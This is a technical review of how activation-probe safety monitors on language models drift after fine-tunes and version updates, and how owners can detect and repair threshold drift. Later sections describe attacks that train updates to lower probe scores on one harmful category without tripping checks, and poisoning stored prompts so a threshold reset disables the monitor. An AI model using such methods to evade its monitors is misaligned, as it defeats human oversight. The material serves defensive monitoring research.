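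The stage of post-training also seems to matter. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous submission, *Fighting the Drift*, that followed frozen probes through supervised, preference and reinforcement training of two models. Most of the gap between the frozen and refitted probes had appeared by the end of the supervised stage. Shire and Kim also found little change in the later post-training steps of OLMo-2 and of Tulu 3, a fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B, which changed the AUROC by at most 0.0007. A company that only adds a round of preference training to a finished chat model may therefore see its probe degrade less than one that trains the model on new example responses.

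The findings on refusal are less reassuring. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane et al., 2024) showed that base models already refuse some harmful requests, though less often than chat models. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training strengthened the existing mechanism, and the same direction controlled refusal before and after. In LLaMA 1 7B, however, the paper found evidence that chat training had added different representations and mechanisms. This may be because LLaMA 1's pretraining data predates November 2022 and so can't contain ChatGPT's refusals. Tsatsos also cites a 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues in which how a model computed refusals depended on the post-training method.

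This doesn't conflict with the stability of the refusal-compliance probes in Duan's benchmark. Despite their name, those probes predict whether XSTest labels a prompt safe or unsafe, not whether the model refuses it. A model can keep recognising harmful requests while the mechanism that turns recognition into refusal changes or breaks. Shire and Kim mention another anonymous submission, which found that in compressed models a harmfulness probe's AUROC was preserved but did not guarantee that the model still refused harmful requests. Even if the medical assistant's probe passes the AUROC test, the company still has to test the assistant's refusals separately.

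## Whether the old threshold still holds after an update

A probe can keep its AUROC and still flag far more or far fewer prompts after an update. In the earlier nine-prompt example, adding 0.8 to every score left the ranking intact but doubled the false-positive rate.

To see how sensitive a strict threshold is, assume that benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of benign prompts, because Φ(2.33) = 0.99. If an update adds δ to every score, the probe flags each benign prompt whose old score was at least 2.33 − δ, so the new false-positive rate is

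1 − Φ(2.33 − δ)

Assume also that harmful scores have the same spread and a mean of 2, which gives an AUROC of Φ(2/√2) = 0.92.

| Added to every score | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.2% | 20% | 0.92 |
| 0 | 1.0% | 37% | 0.92 |
| 0.27 | 2.0% | 48% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 57% | 0.92 |
| 1.3 | 15% | 83% | 0.92 |

If the benign scores shift up by about a quarter of a standard deviation, the false-positive rate doubles, and an equal shift down halves it. The rate is this sensitive because a threshold set for a 1% rate lies in the upper tail of the benign scores, where the number of prompts rises steeply towards the mean.

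### Sixteen public updates

Shire and Kim measured how much real updates change the false-positive rate. For each probe, they set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 1% of a set of benign prompts on the old model, then applied the same probe and threshold to the new model. They repeated this over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts, with one part for setting the threshold and another for testing it, to average out chance variation in the threshold.

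The main measure is the false-positive rate after the update divided by the rate before it, on the same test prompts. A monitor counts as failing closed if this ratio is 2 or more, and as failing open if it is 0.5 or less.

The study's first phase has nine results from seven updates that start from a base model. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine. The second phase has nine results from nine updates, all but one of which start from a chat model. The rate at least doubled in two of these, fell to less than half in one, and stayed between half and double its earlier value in the other six.

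| Update | Phase | Ratio of false-positive rates | True-positive rate before | True-positive rate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 1 | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base to chat | 1 | 2.2 | 41.1% | 53.5% | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B chat to Llama-3.1-8B chat | 2 | 2.3 | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| OLMo-2-7B, preference training | 2 | 1.05 | 82.9% | 83.7% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
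| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 2 | 0.06 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

The two Phase 1 rows use Aegis 2.0 and the three Phase 2 rows use WildGuardMix.

The largest rise was in the first row, where the average false-positive rate went from 1.01% to 15.12%. This closely resembles the last row of the normal example. The ratio is 17.4 rather than 15 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from the individual random splits. With 100,000 benign prompts a day, the monitor would go from about 1,000 false alarms a day to about 15,000.

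In all ten results where the monitor failed closed, it also caught more harmful prompts than before the update. Such an update therefore causes extra false alarms rather than missed attacks, and the company would soon hear about them from its users.

The Mistral update from version 0.1 to 0.2 is more dangerous. The probe caught half as many harmful prompts as before but raised almost no false alarms, so user complaints would not reveal the problem. Only one of the 18 results shows this pattern, which is too few to estimate how often updates make a monitor fail open. The release also changed how the model encodes word positions and how far back it can attend, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

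Four of the ten fail-closed results, including the two Llama rows in the table, are borderline because the middle 95% of their ratios from the random splits includes values below 2. Shire and Kim also chose the limits of 2 and 0.5 after seeing some of the Phase 1 scores. The sizes of the changes, which range from 1.6 to 17.4 in Phase 1, are therefore more informative than the count of eight out of nine.

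### Why the phases aren't comparable

It would be natural to conclude that turning a base model into a chat model upsets thresholds, while updating a finished chat model usually doesn't. But the two phases also differ in other ways:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the prompt | Raw text | Chat template for chat models |
| Tokens averaged | All | Only the user's, for chat models |
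| Test data | Mostly Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix |
| Benign prompts that set the threshold | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Choice of updates | No written rule | Rule fixed before any test scores existed |

Any of these could explain part of the difference. In Phase 1, for instance, the chat models received prompts without the template used in their training, which may have shifted their activations in ways that wouldn't occur in normal use.

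The way the probe reads the prompt may determine whether the monitor fails open or closed. With the last-position probes from Shire and Kim's repeat of the chat-model tests, the ratio for the update from Llama-3 chat to Llama-3.1 chat was 0.495 instead of 2.3, so the monitor failed open instead of closed. For Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio was 0.24 instead of 1.03. The newly selected layer and regularisation may also have contributed to these differences. Either way, a company can't assume that its own probe will behave like the one in the table, even for the same update.

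Some independent evidence supports the idea that chat models are safer to update. Shire and Kim report that *The base case*, an anonymous submission from October 2026, tested probes across the training stages of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, with thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate. The probes' rankings held up but their thresholds drifted, and the drift was smaller when the updated model had already been through post-training than when it was a base model. The later post-training steps in Phase 2, two each for OLMo-2 and Tulu 3, are consistent with this, with ratios between 0.78 and 1.06.

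### A 5% target

With the threshold set for 5% false positives, the monitor failed closed in only five of Shire and Kim's 18 results, and it failed open in the same one as before. The less strict threshold looks safer than the 1% threshold largely because of the arithmetic of the ratio. In the normal example, adding 0.3 to every score multiplies a 1% rate by 2.1 but a 5% rate by only 1.8. The measured ratios for Llama-3.1-8B, base to chat, are almost the same, at 2.15 and 1.83. The same shift in scores therefore pushes the ratio past the limit of 2 at the 1% threshold but not at the 5% threshold.

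The false-alarm rate rises more in absolute terms at the looser threshold. In the normal example, a 5% rate rises to about 9%, while a 1% rate rises to 2.1%.

Shire and Kim also used a test that doesn't depend on the limit of 2. It detects a change when the new model's false-positive rate misses the target by clearly more than the old model's rate does on fresh benign prompts. On Aegis 2.0, it detected a change in two of the seven Phase 1 updates at a 1% target and in six at a 5% target. This is partly because about 50 of the 1,000 stored prompts lie above a 5% threshold, compared with about 10 above a 1% threshold, so chance affects the rate less at 5%. Shire and Kim say they don't know why the two tests disagree about which target is more fragile, so it makes sense for an owner to measure the rate at the target in use.

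### Benign prompts that sound harmful

An average over all benign prompts can hide a large change on the prompts that matter most to a particular service, such as the alarming-sounding questions that users ask the medical assistant. XSTest's 250 safe prompts sound alarming in a similar way, though they aren't medical.

After Microsoft updated Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe flagged ordinary benign prompts 1.17 times as often, but it flagged XSTest's safe prompts 2.2 times as often. An owner who checked only ordinary prompts would have concluded that the threshold still worked. After Mistral's update from base to chat, a probe at layer 16 flagged 48% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 5%, and 90% of its unsafe prompts, up from 42%. The update therefore mostly raised the probe's scores on both safe and unsafe prompts.

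Tsatsos found a similar rise after distillation. The same probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmful-sounding but benign prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models, although their AUROC on OR-Bench changed by no more than 0.042. Their default threshold isn't set for a particular false-positive rate, so these figures are better evidence of the direction of the change than of how a tuned monitor would perform.

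A threshold can also fail when only the prompts change. Tsatsos set a second threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. On the same base models, it caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, because these received lower scores. Scoring the same stored prompts on the model before and after the medical fine-tune would isolate the fine-tune's effect.

### Fine-tunes on known data

None of the public updates is a medical fine-tune, and their developers changed many things at once. Shire and Kim's own LoRA adapters for the Mistral-7B base model give a cleaner comparison, because only the training data and the number of steps differ. These are the results after 25 training steps on general instructions (Alpaca) and on safety data (PKU-SafeRLHF):

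| | Alpaca | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Typical factor by which the false-positive rate missed its target, over all layers tested | 1.6 | 10 |
| Change in true-positive rate at layer 12 | +4 points | +27 points |
| Length of the average shift in benign activations | 29 | 51 |
| Cosine of the angle between the shift and the probe's direction | −0.001 | 0.041 |
| Shift along the probe's direction (length × cosine) | −0.04 | 2.1 |

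The lengths are in standardised units and, like the cosines, come from layer 12.

Both shifts are almost perpendicular to the probe's direction, but the safety data moved benign activations much further along it. A cosine of 0.041 is more than three times the typical value for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, about 0.012, and a long shift changes the score a lot even at a small cosine. Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training moving benign prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful, but they did not test whether it is the cause.

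On both datasets, the false-positive rate was furthest from its target after 25 steps of fine-tuning and closer after 100 or 400, contrary to what Shire and Kim had predicted. So a company can't assume that the old threshold still holds after a brief fine-tune.

The HH-harmless adapters, whose training data overlapped with the test set, gave results much like those for PKU-SafeRLHF. The results suggest that a company that mixes refusal examples into its medical data should expect more false alarms than one that trains on medical text alone, though each adapter comes from a single training run on a single base model.

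A general measure of similarity between the two models' activations wouldn't have given a reliable warning. One such measure is centred kernel alignment, which equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry. Between the Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B base models, it was at least 0.993 at every layer, but the false-positive rate more than tripled after the update.

### How much rounding errors matter

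Scores also change slightly even when the model stays the same. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can round to different results. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order when the batch size (the number of prompts it handles at once) changes, which gives the same prompt slightly different activations.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how batch size and number format affect probes for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The batch sizes were 4, 8 and 16, and the formats were float32, which uses 32 bits per number, and the less precise bfloat16 and float16, which use 16. Khatri trained each probe under one configuration, ran it under the others, and counted how many individual verdicts changed.

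| What the probe reads | Verdicts that changed | Where the generated text was the same | Where it differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Rounding rarely changes the verdict of a probe that reads the prompt. In about 202,000 float32 comparisons where only the batch size differed, no verdict changed.

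Probes that read the response are less stable because rounding can change the response. When two next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference decides which one the model produces, and the text after it then changes too. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 changed the first token for 2.1% of prompts and the 20th token for 25%. An input classifier that scores responses would also receive the changed text, so this instability isn't specific to probes.

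The changes also went in both directions about equally often, whereas the updates that Shire and Kim tested usually shifted scores one way. The true-positive rate at 1% false positives changed by at most 0.34 percentage points. But the tasks were movie-review sentiment and spam detection, and Khatri expects safety probes with strict thresholds to be more sensitive. Production servers also often use much larger batches.

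Shire and Kim checked a strict safety threshold by running one Mistral model with the same weights on two types of graphics processor. The activations differed at 16 of the 17 layers tested, but the ratio of false-positive rates stayed between 0.9995 and 1.0029. Rounding differences therefore can't plausibly explain a doubling of the rate, at least on that model.

Gemma-3-4B is the one exception to these reassuring results, because its activations exceed the largest number that float16 can store. In Khatri's runs, every activation at the three deeper layers tested became "not a number". Comparing such a value with a threshold always gives false, so a monitor that doesn't check for this would flag nothing.

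### Shift and stretch

The normal example assumed that an update adds the same number to every score. Real updates also change how widely the scores spread. Shire and Kim's two-moment model tests whether these two changes, in the mean and the standard deviation, are enough to explain the new false-positive rate. It works in three steps:

1. Score a set of benign prompts with the probe on both models. Call the mean and standard deviation μ₀ and σ₀ on the old model, and μ₁ and σ₁ on the new one.
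2. Shift and stretch each old score s so that the whole set has the new mean and standard deviation: s′ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀
3. Divide the share of the adjusted scores s′ at or above the threshold by the share of the old scores at or above it. The result is the modelled ratio of false-positive rates.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 1 and that an update changes the mean from −4 to −3 and the standard deviation from 2 to 2.2. A benign prompt that used to score 0.2 gets an adjusted score of −3 + 4.2 × 1.1 = 1.62, so it counts as a new false alarm. The same is true of every benign prompt whose old score was between −0.36 and 1.

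This doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed. The adjusted scores keep the shape of the old ones, including any unusually long tail.

Shire and Kim recorded their predictions before they had any test scores, then tested the model on 63 combinations of update and layer from Phase 2. The modelled ratio was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured ratio in 90.5% of the combinations, compared with 73.0% for a simpler version that adjusted only the mean.

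Those figures include many combinations in which the false-positive rate hardly changed, and those are easy to predict. Among the 22 in which it changed noticeably, the full model predicted the rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 77.3% of cases, and the mean-only version did so in 40.9%. The gap was larger in Phase 1, at 85.8% against 26.7%. Correcting for the change in average score but not the change in spread would therefore often leave the false-positive rate wrong.

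The model explains changes in the false-positive rate but doesn't forecast them, because it requires the new mean and standard deviation of the same prompts used to measure that rate.

### Estimating the new false-positive rate

An owner can turn the same idea into a check that needs no labelled harmful prompts. The estimated-rate check uses only the benign prompts that originally set the threshold. After the update, the owner scores them on the new model, computes the means and standard deviations as before, and calculates

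G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

where T is the threshold. The top of the fraction is the share of benign prompts that would score above T on the new model if the scores were normally distributed, and the bottom is the same share on the old model. Shire and Kim average G over five versions of the probe trained on different samples. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

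With the invented numbers above:

1. On the old model, the threshold is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated rate is 0.62%.
2. On the new model, it is (1 + 3)/2.2 = 1.82 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated rate is 3.45%.
3. G is 3.45/0.62 ≈ 5.6, so the check raises an alarm.

The estimate for the old model needn't equal the true rate. If real scores have more extreme values than a normal distribution, both estimates will be too low, and some of the error cancels when one is divided by the other.

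Shire and Kim tested the check on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from Phase 1. On an average random split, the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved in about 103 of them. They compared the check with three alternatives. The AUROC rule raises an alarm if the probe has a big drop or an operational failure by Duan's criteria. The direct count compares how many stored benign prompts score above the threshold before and after the update. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks for any difference between the old and new score distributions.

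| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated-rate check | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule missed nearly all the damage. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the most, but it also flagged almost half of the undamaged combinations, because scores can change in many ways that don't affect the upper tail.

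The direct count did about as well as the estimate and is simpler, so an owner with 1,000 or more stored prompts could use the count. The estimate is more useful with fewer prompts. Only about two of 200 benign prompts lie above a 1% threshold, so a count can easily double by chance, while the estimate uses the mean and standard deviation of all 200. In a separate test with 200 prompts, the estimate separated damaged from undamaged combinations better than the count.

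The check was less reliable for some updates. In the update from the base to the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, the rate doubled or halved at about three layers on an average split, but the check detected only one of them. It also raised many more false alarms when Shire and Kim artificially shifted the new model's scores by constants. In that test, it cleared only 56.8% of the undamaged cases, though it still flagged 95.1% of the damaged ones.

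If the check raises an alarm, the owner can set a new threshold from the same stored prompts. If it doesn't, the probe may still have become worse at catching harmful requests, because the check uses only benign scores. Shire and Kim demonstrated this with an attack that trained updates to lower the probe's scores for one category of harmful prompts and leave all other behavior unchanged. For one of the three categories they targeted, three of five attempts cut detection by at least 10 percentage points without triggering either the estimated-rate check or the AUROC rule. A small set of labelled harmful prompts from each category, kept secret from whoever supplied the update, revealed the loss. Shire and Kim designed that test after seeing the attack's results and did not try it against an attacker who knew about it.

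## Which parts of a probe to re-fit, from cheapest to most costly

The owner of a probe can re-estimate its threshold, standardisation statistics, direction or layer on the updated model and leave the other parts alone. Most of these repairs need no new labels, because labels that mark requests as harmful or benign still apply after the medical fine-tune. The company only has to run the stored prompts through the new model. It needs new labels if it no longer has the old prompts, or if the labels describe the model's behaviour, as they do for a probe that predicts unsafe responses.

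### Resetting the threshold

To reset the threshold, the owner runs the stored benign prompts through the updated model, scores them with the old probe, and moves the threshold to the score that 1% of them reach. With 1,000 prompts, this is about the tenth-highest score. The owner must have kept the prompts themselves, because the probe may score them differently on the updated model.

Shire and Kim tested this on the nine Phase 1 results, which come from updates to base models. The average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target with the stored prompts, and between 0.96 and 1.02 times with fresh benign prompts from the same source. These results include the Mistral update that had raised the rate to 15%.

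These are averages over many random splits, and a company that resets its threshold once may get a worse result. If the stored prompts come from the same distribution as the benign traffic, the true false-positive rate at the k-th highest of n scores follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. At the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, the rate averages 1%, but 95% of the time it falls between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With 5,000 prompts, that range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%. To be 95% sure of staying below 1% with 1,000 prompts, a company would have to use the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth, and would catch fewer harmful prompts.

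Resetting the threshold doesn't always restore the old true-positive rate. On Aegis 2.0, the Mistral probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset. On WildGuardMix, the rate fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. In the other seven results, it stayed close to its old value or rose. The reset can't improve how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. It only changes the trade-off between misses and false alarms.

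The stored prompts also have to resemble the current traffic. Shire and Kim report that *The base case*, the anonymous study of probes across training stages, found that a reset restored the rate only if the benign prompts came from the population the owner had used to validate the threshold. The medical assistant's stored set should therefore include benign clinical questions.

#### Using unlabelled traffic instead

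An owner without stored benign prompts might use recent traffic to reset the threshold. Shire and Kim's quantile transfer finds the old threshold's rank among the old scores of 1,000 traffic prompts, then sets the new threshold at the same rank among the new scores of those prompts. If 1% of the traffic is harmful both before and after the update, this works nearly as well as using stored prompts, with false-positive rates of 0.98 to 1.09 times the target.

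Keeping the flag rate fixed goes wrong when the share of harmful prompts changes. If the share rises, the monitor becomes more lenient. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, benign prompts have a mean score of 0 and harmful ones a mean of 2, and the threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign prompts and 37% of harmful ones. If 1% of the traffic is harmful, the monitor flags about 14 prompts in 1,000. If 5% is harmful after the update, more prompts score high, so the threshold has to rise to about 2.78 to keep flagging 14 in 1,000. The false-positive rate then falls to 0.3% and the true-positive rate to 22%. Shire and Kim measured almost the same on Aegis 2.0, with false-positive rates of 0.12 to 0.31 times the target and true-positive rates of 21% to 23%.

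You can't tell from unlabelled scores whether the model or the traffic has changed. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous submission, *Rankings Survive, Scales Drift*, which studied probes that predict a vision-language model's errors. The paper showed that no correction computed from unlabelled scores alone can be right for every update.

#### Poisoned stored prompts

About ten prompts determine the threshold, so anyone who can add ten prompts to the stored set can disable the monitor. Shire and Kim replaced 1% of a 1,000-prompt set with the harmful prompts that the probe scored highest after the update. The reset then put the threshold above every benign prompt's score, and the monitor flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. With 1% replaced, quantile transfer still flagged 15% to 49%, because it already allows for some harmful prompts near the top of the scores, but it failed as badly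 once the attacker controlled 2% of the set.

Mislabelled prompts can do the same damage without an attacker. A person can check for them quickly by reading the ten or so stored prompts that score at or above the new threshold. If several are plainly harmful, the owner should remove them and set the threshold again.

### Re-estimating the standardisation

In the first section's example, the company's fine-tune raised the first coordinate of the doctor's question from 3.0 to 3.5, and the score rose from −0.1 to 0.7. If the fine-tune raised that coordinate by 0.5 for every prompt, the coordinate's mean rises from 2.0 to 2.5. Subtracting the new mean returns the doctor's question to its old score of −0.1.

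Let mᵢ and sᵢ be the mean and standard deviation of coordinate i. The score of an activation a is

Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ + b

Replacing each mean mᵢ with a new mean mᵢ′ adds Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − mᵢ′)/sᵢ to every prompt's score. This sum is the same for all prompts, so re-estimating the means has the same effect as moving the threshold and can't change the AUROC. Re-estimating the standard deviations can change the AUROC because it alters the coordinates' relative weights, wᵢ/sᵢ.

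In Shire and Kim's data, re-estimating only the means gave about 76% of the improvement from full restandardisation, pooled over seven updates. For five of those updates, the improvement was too uncertain to calculate a separate share.

The reference prompts must have the same mix of classes as the probe's training prompts. Those were half harmful and half benign, so the old means lie midway between the two classes. If the owner re-estimates them on benign prompts only, they move to the centre of the benign class, and every score rises by half the gap between the classes. In the normal example, the gap is 2, so every score rises by 1 and the false-positive rate becomes

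1 − Φ(2.33 − 1) = 9.2%

even if the update did nothing at all.

Ordinary traffic causes the same problem because it is nearly all benign. When Shire and Kim restandardised on traffic with 1% harmful prompts, the false-positive rate was 4.7 to 9.8 times its target on Aegis 2.0, and 22 and 24 times on WildGuardMix. The larger errors on WildGuardMix make sense because the probes separate its classes more widely, so a shift of half the gap is larger. Restandardising on traffic or on benign prompts was worse than doing nothing in eight of the nine results.

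Restandardising with the original balanced training prompts brought the rate back to between 1.01 and 1.71 times its target. Resetting the threshold was more accurate and didn't require any harmful prompts, but it leaves the scores unchanged. Restandardisation is therefore mainly worth considering if other software uses the scores themselves, for instance to combine them with a guard model's.

### Mapping the new activations back

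Realignment leaves the probe alone and changes its input. The owner runs the same prompts through the source model and the variant, and fits a map that turns the variant's activations into estimates of the source model's. Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the average activations of these prompts in the source model and the variant. A typical map is

â = A(a − μ₁) + μ₀

where a is an activation in the variant, A is a square matrix, and â is what the old probe reads. The prompts need no labels, but the owner needs either the old model or its stored activations. For 1,000 prompts with 4,096 coordinates at 16 bits each, these take about 8 megabytes per layer, so it makes sense to save them before retiring a model.

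For a linear probe, the map adds no computation at serving time. If v is the probe's weights, each divided by its coordinate's standard deviation, then v·(Aa) = (Aᵀv)·a, so the old probe on mapped activations is the same as a new linear probe with the direction Aᵀv and a different offset. Realignment therefore estimates a new direction from the old one without using labels.

#### Ridge regression

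Let xᵢ be the activation of prompt i in the variant and yᵢ its activation in the source model, each with the average subtracted. Ridge regression finds the matrix A that minimises

Σ ‖Axᵢ − yᵢ‖² + λ‖A‖²

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. Setting the derivative to zero gives

A = (Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ)(Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The penalty λ is necessary because A has 16.8 million entries for a model with 4,096 coordinates. With only 1,000 prompts, infinitely many matrices fit the data perfectly, and most of them would work badly on new prompts.

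The penalty also shrinks the mapped activations toward their average. Suppose activations have a single coordinate, which the update didn't change, and its values on two prompts are −1 and 1. The correct multiplier is 1, but ridge regression with λ = 0.5 gives 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8, so every mapped activation is 20% closer to the average than it should be.

Using too few reference prompts causes a related loss. The ridge map sets to zero any part of an activation that lies outside the directions in which the reference prompts vary, and 1,000 prompts can't span all 4,096 dimensions.

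#### Orthogonal Procrustes

The orthogonal Procrustes method allows only rotations and reflections, which keep all lengths and angles the same. It finds the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises Σ ‖Qxᵢ − yᵢ‖². Expanding the square gives

Σ ‖xᵢ‖² + Σ ‖yᵢ‖² − 2 Σ yᵢ·(Qxᵢ)

because ‖Qxᵢ‖ = ‖xᵢ‖. Only the last term depends on Q, so the best Q makes Σ yᵢ·(Qxᵢ) as large as possible. The solution comes from a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). If Σ xᵢyᵢᵀ = USVᵀ, then

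Q = VUᵀ

so the method keeps the rotations and drops the stretch S.

If an update rotated every activation by 90°, so that (2, 0) became (0, 2), the Procrustes map would reverse the rotation. If the update also halved every activation, ridge regression could undo the halving, but the Procrustes map couldn't. The Procrustes map does have the advantage that it never shrinks the activations.

### Two studies of realignment

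Duan tested realignment as one of five options, ordered from least to most effort: do nothing, realign without labels, recalibrate the scores, fit a new probe on a few labels, and retrain fully. Duan assigned each combination of model, task, update and layer the first option that either recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. Duan wrote the repaired probe as the old probe applied to a mapped activation, but didn't say how to fit the map.

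Of 216 combinations, 105 needed no repair. Realignment repaired all of the other 111:

| Task | Combinations that needed repair | AUROC on the source model | AUROC after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 51 of 54 | 0.855 | 0.853–0.861 |
| Harmfulness | 27 of 54 | 0.951 | 0.954–0.958 |
| High-stakes | 24 of 54 | – | – |
| Refusal-compliance | 9 of 54 | – | – |

The criterion is lenient, since a probe whose AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 would count as repaired at 0.88. But the privacy and harmfulness probes far exceeded it, recovering nearly all the AUROC they had lost. The privacy result is the most impressive because those probes had lost the most.

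Duan also tried random rotations, and maps fitted after shuffling which activation belonged to which prompt. Both made the probes much worse, so the benefit came from matching the same prompts across the two models. One map per model, update and layer worked for all four tasks, which would suit a company with several probes on one layer. But because realignment was always enough, the grid doesn't show how well the more demanding steps would have worked.

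Realignment looks much worse in Shire and Kim's results. They fitted both kinds of map on stored benign prompts, kept the old threshold, and checked whether the false-positive rate came within a factor of 1.5 of its target. They tested nine cases in each of three groups. The first numeric column of this table is calculated from their published ratios of the false-positive rate after each update to the rate before it.

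| Group | Off by more than 1.5 with no repair | With the ridge map | With the Procrustes map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, updates to base models | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Phase 2, mostly updates to chat models | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Their own LoRA fine-tunes | – | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

In Phase 2, six of the nine probes needed no repair by this criterion, and ridge realignment pushed all six off target.

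The two studies measured success differently. Duan's criterion uses only AUROC, so a map can meet it and still double the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim found that the realigned probes kept their AUROC by this criterion in every case, but the frozen probes had too, so there was no AUROC loss for realignment to correct.

Shrinkage may be why the ridge map did so badly. In the normal example, suppose the map shrinks all scores by 20% towards the benign average of 0. The order of the scores stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.92. But the benign standard deviation becomes 0.8, so at the old threshold the false-positive rate falls to 1 − Φ(2.33/0.8) = 0.2%, and the true-positive rate falls from 37% to 18%. A map can therefore pass Duan's test perfectly and still halve the number of attacks the monitor catches.

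Shrinkage is probably only part of the explanation. With the Procrustes map, the new mean and standard deviation of benign scores explained the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in every case. With the ridge map, they did so in only 56% of Phase 1 cases and 63% of Phase 2 cases, so the map must also have changed the shape of the upper tail.

The choice of reference prompts may also matter. In another test, Shire and Kim fitted the ridge map on the probe's training prompts and another 1,000 harmful prompts. They had predicted this repair would be worse than no repair in at least four of seven updates, but it was worse in none.

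*Fighting the Drift*, the anonymous study that followed probes through several training stages, reports a mixed result that falls between these two. According to Shire and Kim's summary, alignment without labels closed much of the gap between a frozen probe and one re-fitted on the new model, but it sometimes performed worse than the re-fitted probe, and sometimes worse than even the frozen one.

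If a probe has lost AUROC, its owner can reasonably try realignment, then reset the threshold on the mapped activations. The threshold should be set on different prompts from those used to fit the map. A ridge map fits those prompts more closely than new ones, so their scores would be a poor guide to how new traffic will score.

One advantage of realignment over a threshold reset is that a few bad reference prompts matter less, because every prompt contributes to the map. When Shire and Kim poisoned up to 1% of the reference prompts, the false-positive rate changed by a factor of two or more in only 5 of 162 cases.

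### Anchored probes

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map by changing what the probe reads from the start. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, the probe reads how an activation relates to those of a fixed set of anchor prompts. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them. With anchor activations p₁ to pₖ, the input to the probe is then

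(cos(a, p₁), cos(a, p₂), …, cos(a, pₖ))

A probe can take as input the angles between a prompt's activations and those of a fixed set of anchor prompts. If an update rotates all activations together, these angles stay the same, so the owner doesn't need to re-fit the probe. They only need to run the anchor prompts through the new model, which doesn't require labels or the old model.

Bakker and Louizos tested quantised, LoRA and QLoRA versions of Qwen2.5, and anchored probes kept more of their performance than ordinary ones. The method can't fix an ordinary probe that has already gone wrong, because it requires training a new probe on these coordinates. It also doesn't protect against an update that moves some kinds of prompt more than others, because that changes the angles. Shire and Kim report the improvement from this work as a smaller change in AUROC, so the owner of an anchored probe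 should still check its threshold.

### A new direction from a few labels

If the company has lost its old labelled prompts, it can label a few new ones and compute a new difference of means on the updated model. Sadhu and colleagues did this for their regulatory-violation probe on fine-tunes of three models, and they say each fit used ten labelled pairs.

| Model | AUROC after re-fitting | Change from the model before fine-tuning |
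|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.962 | |
| – medical fine-tune | 0.958 | −0.004 |
| – code fine-tune | 0.962 | 0.000 |
| – general instruction fine-tune (Dolly) | 0.956 | −0.006 |
| – safety fine-tune | 0.962 | 0.000 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.953 | |
| – finance fine-tune | 0.948 | −0.005 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.953 | |
| – finance fine-tune | 0.951 | −0.002 |

All the fine-tunes stayed within 0.007 of their starting models, which shows that none of them removed the information the probe needs. This is encouraging for the medical assistant, since one of them is a medical fine-tune of the same chat model.

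The table doesn't show that re-fitting was necessary. Sadhu and colleagues compare each new direction with the one fitted on the original model, but they don't score the old direction on the fine-tuned model, where it might also have reached 0.95.

The "ten pairs" don't include the separate labelled prompts that each fit used to choose the layer and the threshold, as in the paper's other experiments. Fitting the direction may also have used more than ten pairs. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B score the same 0.962 and 0.953 in another of the paper's experiments, which followed the main procedure of fitting the direction on all the training pairs. On Llama-3.2-1B, the only model with a published comparison, cutting the training data to ten pairs lowered AUROC by 0.013. It would be surprising if the same cut made no difference at all on two larger models.

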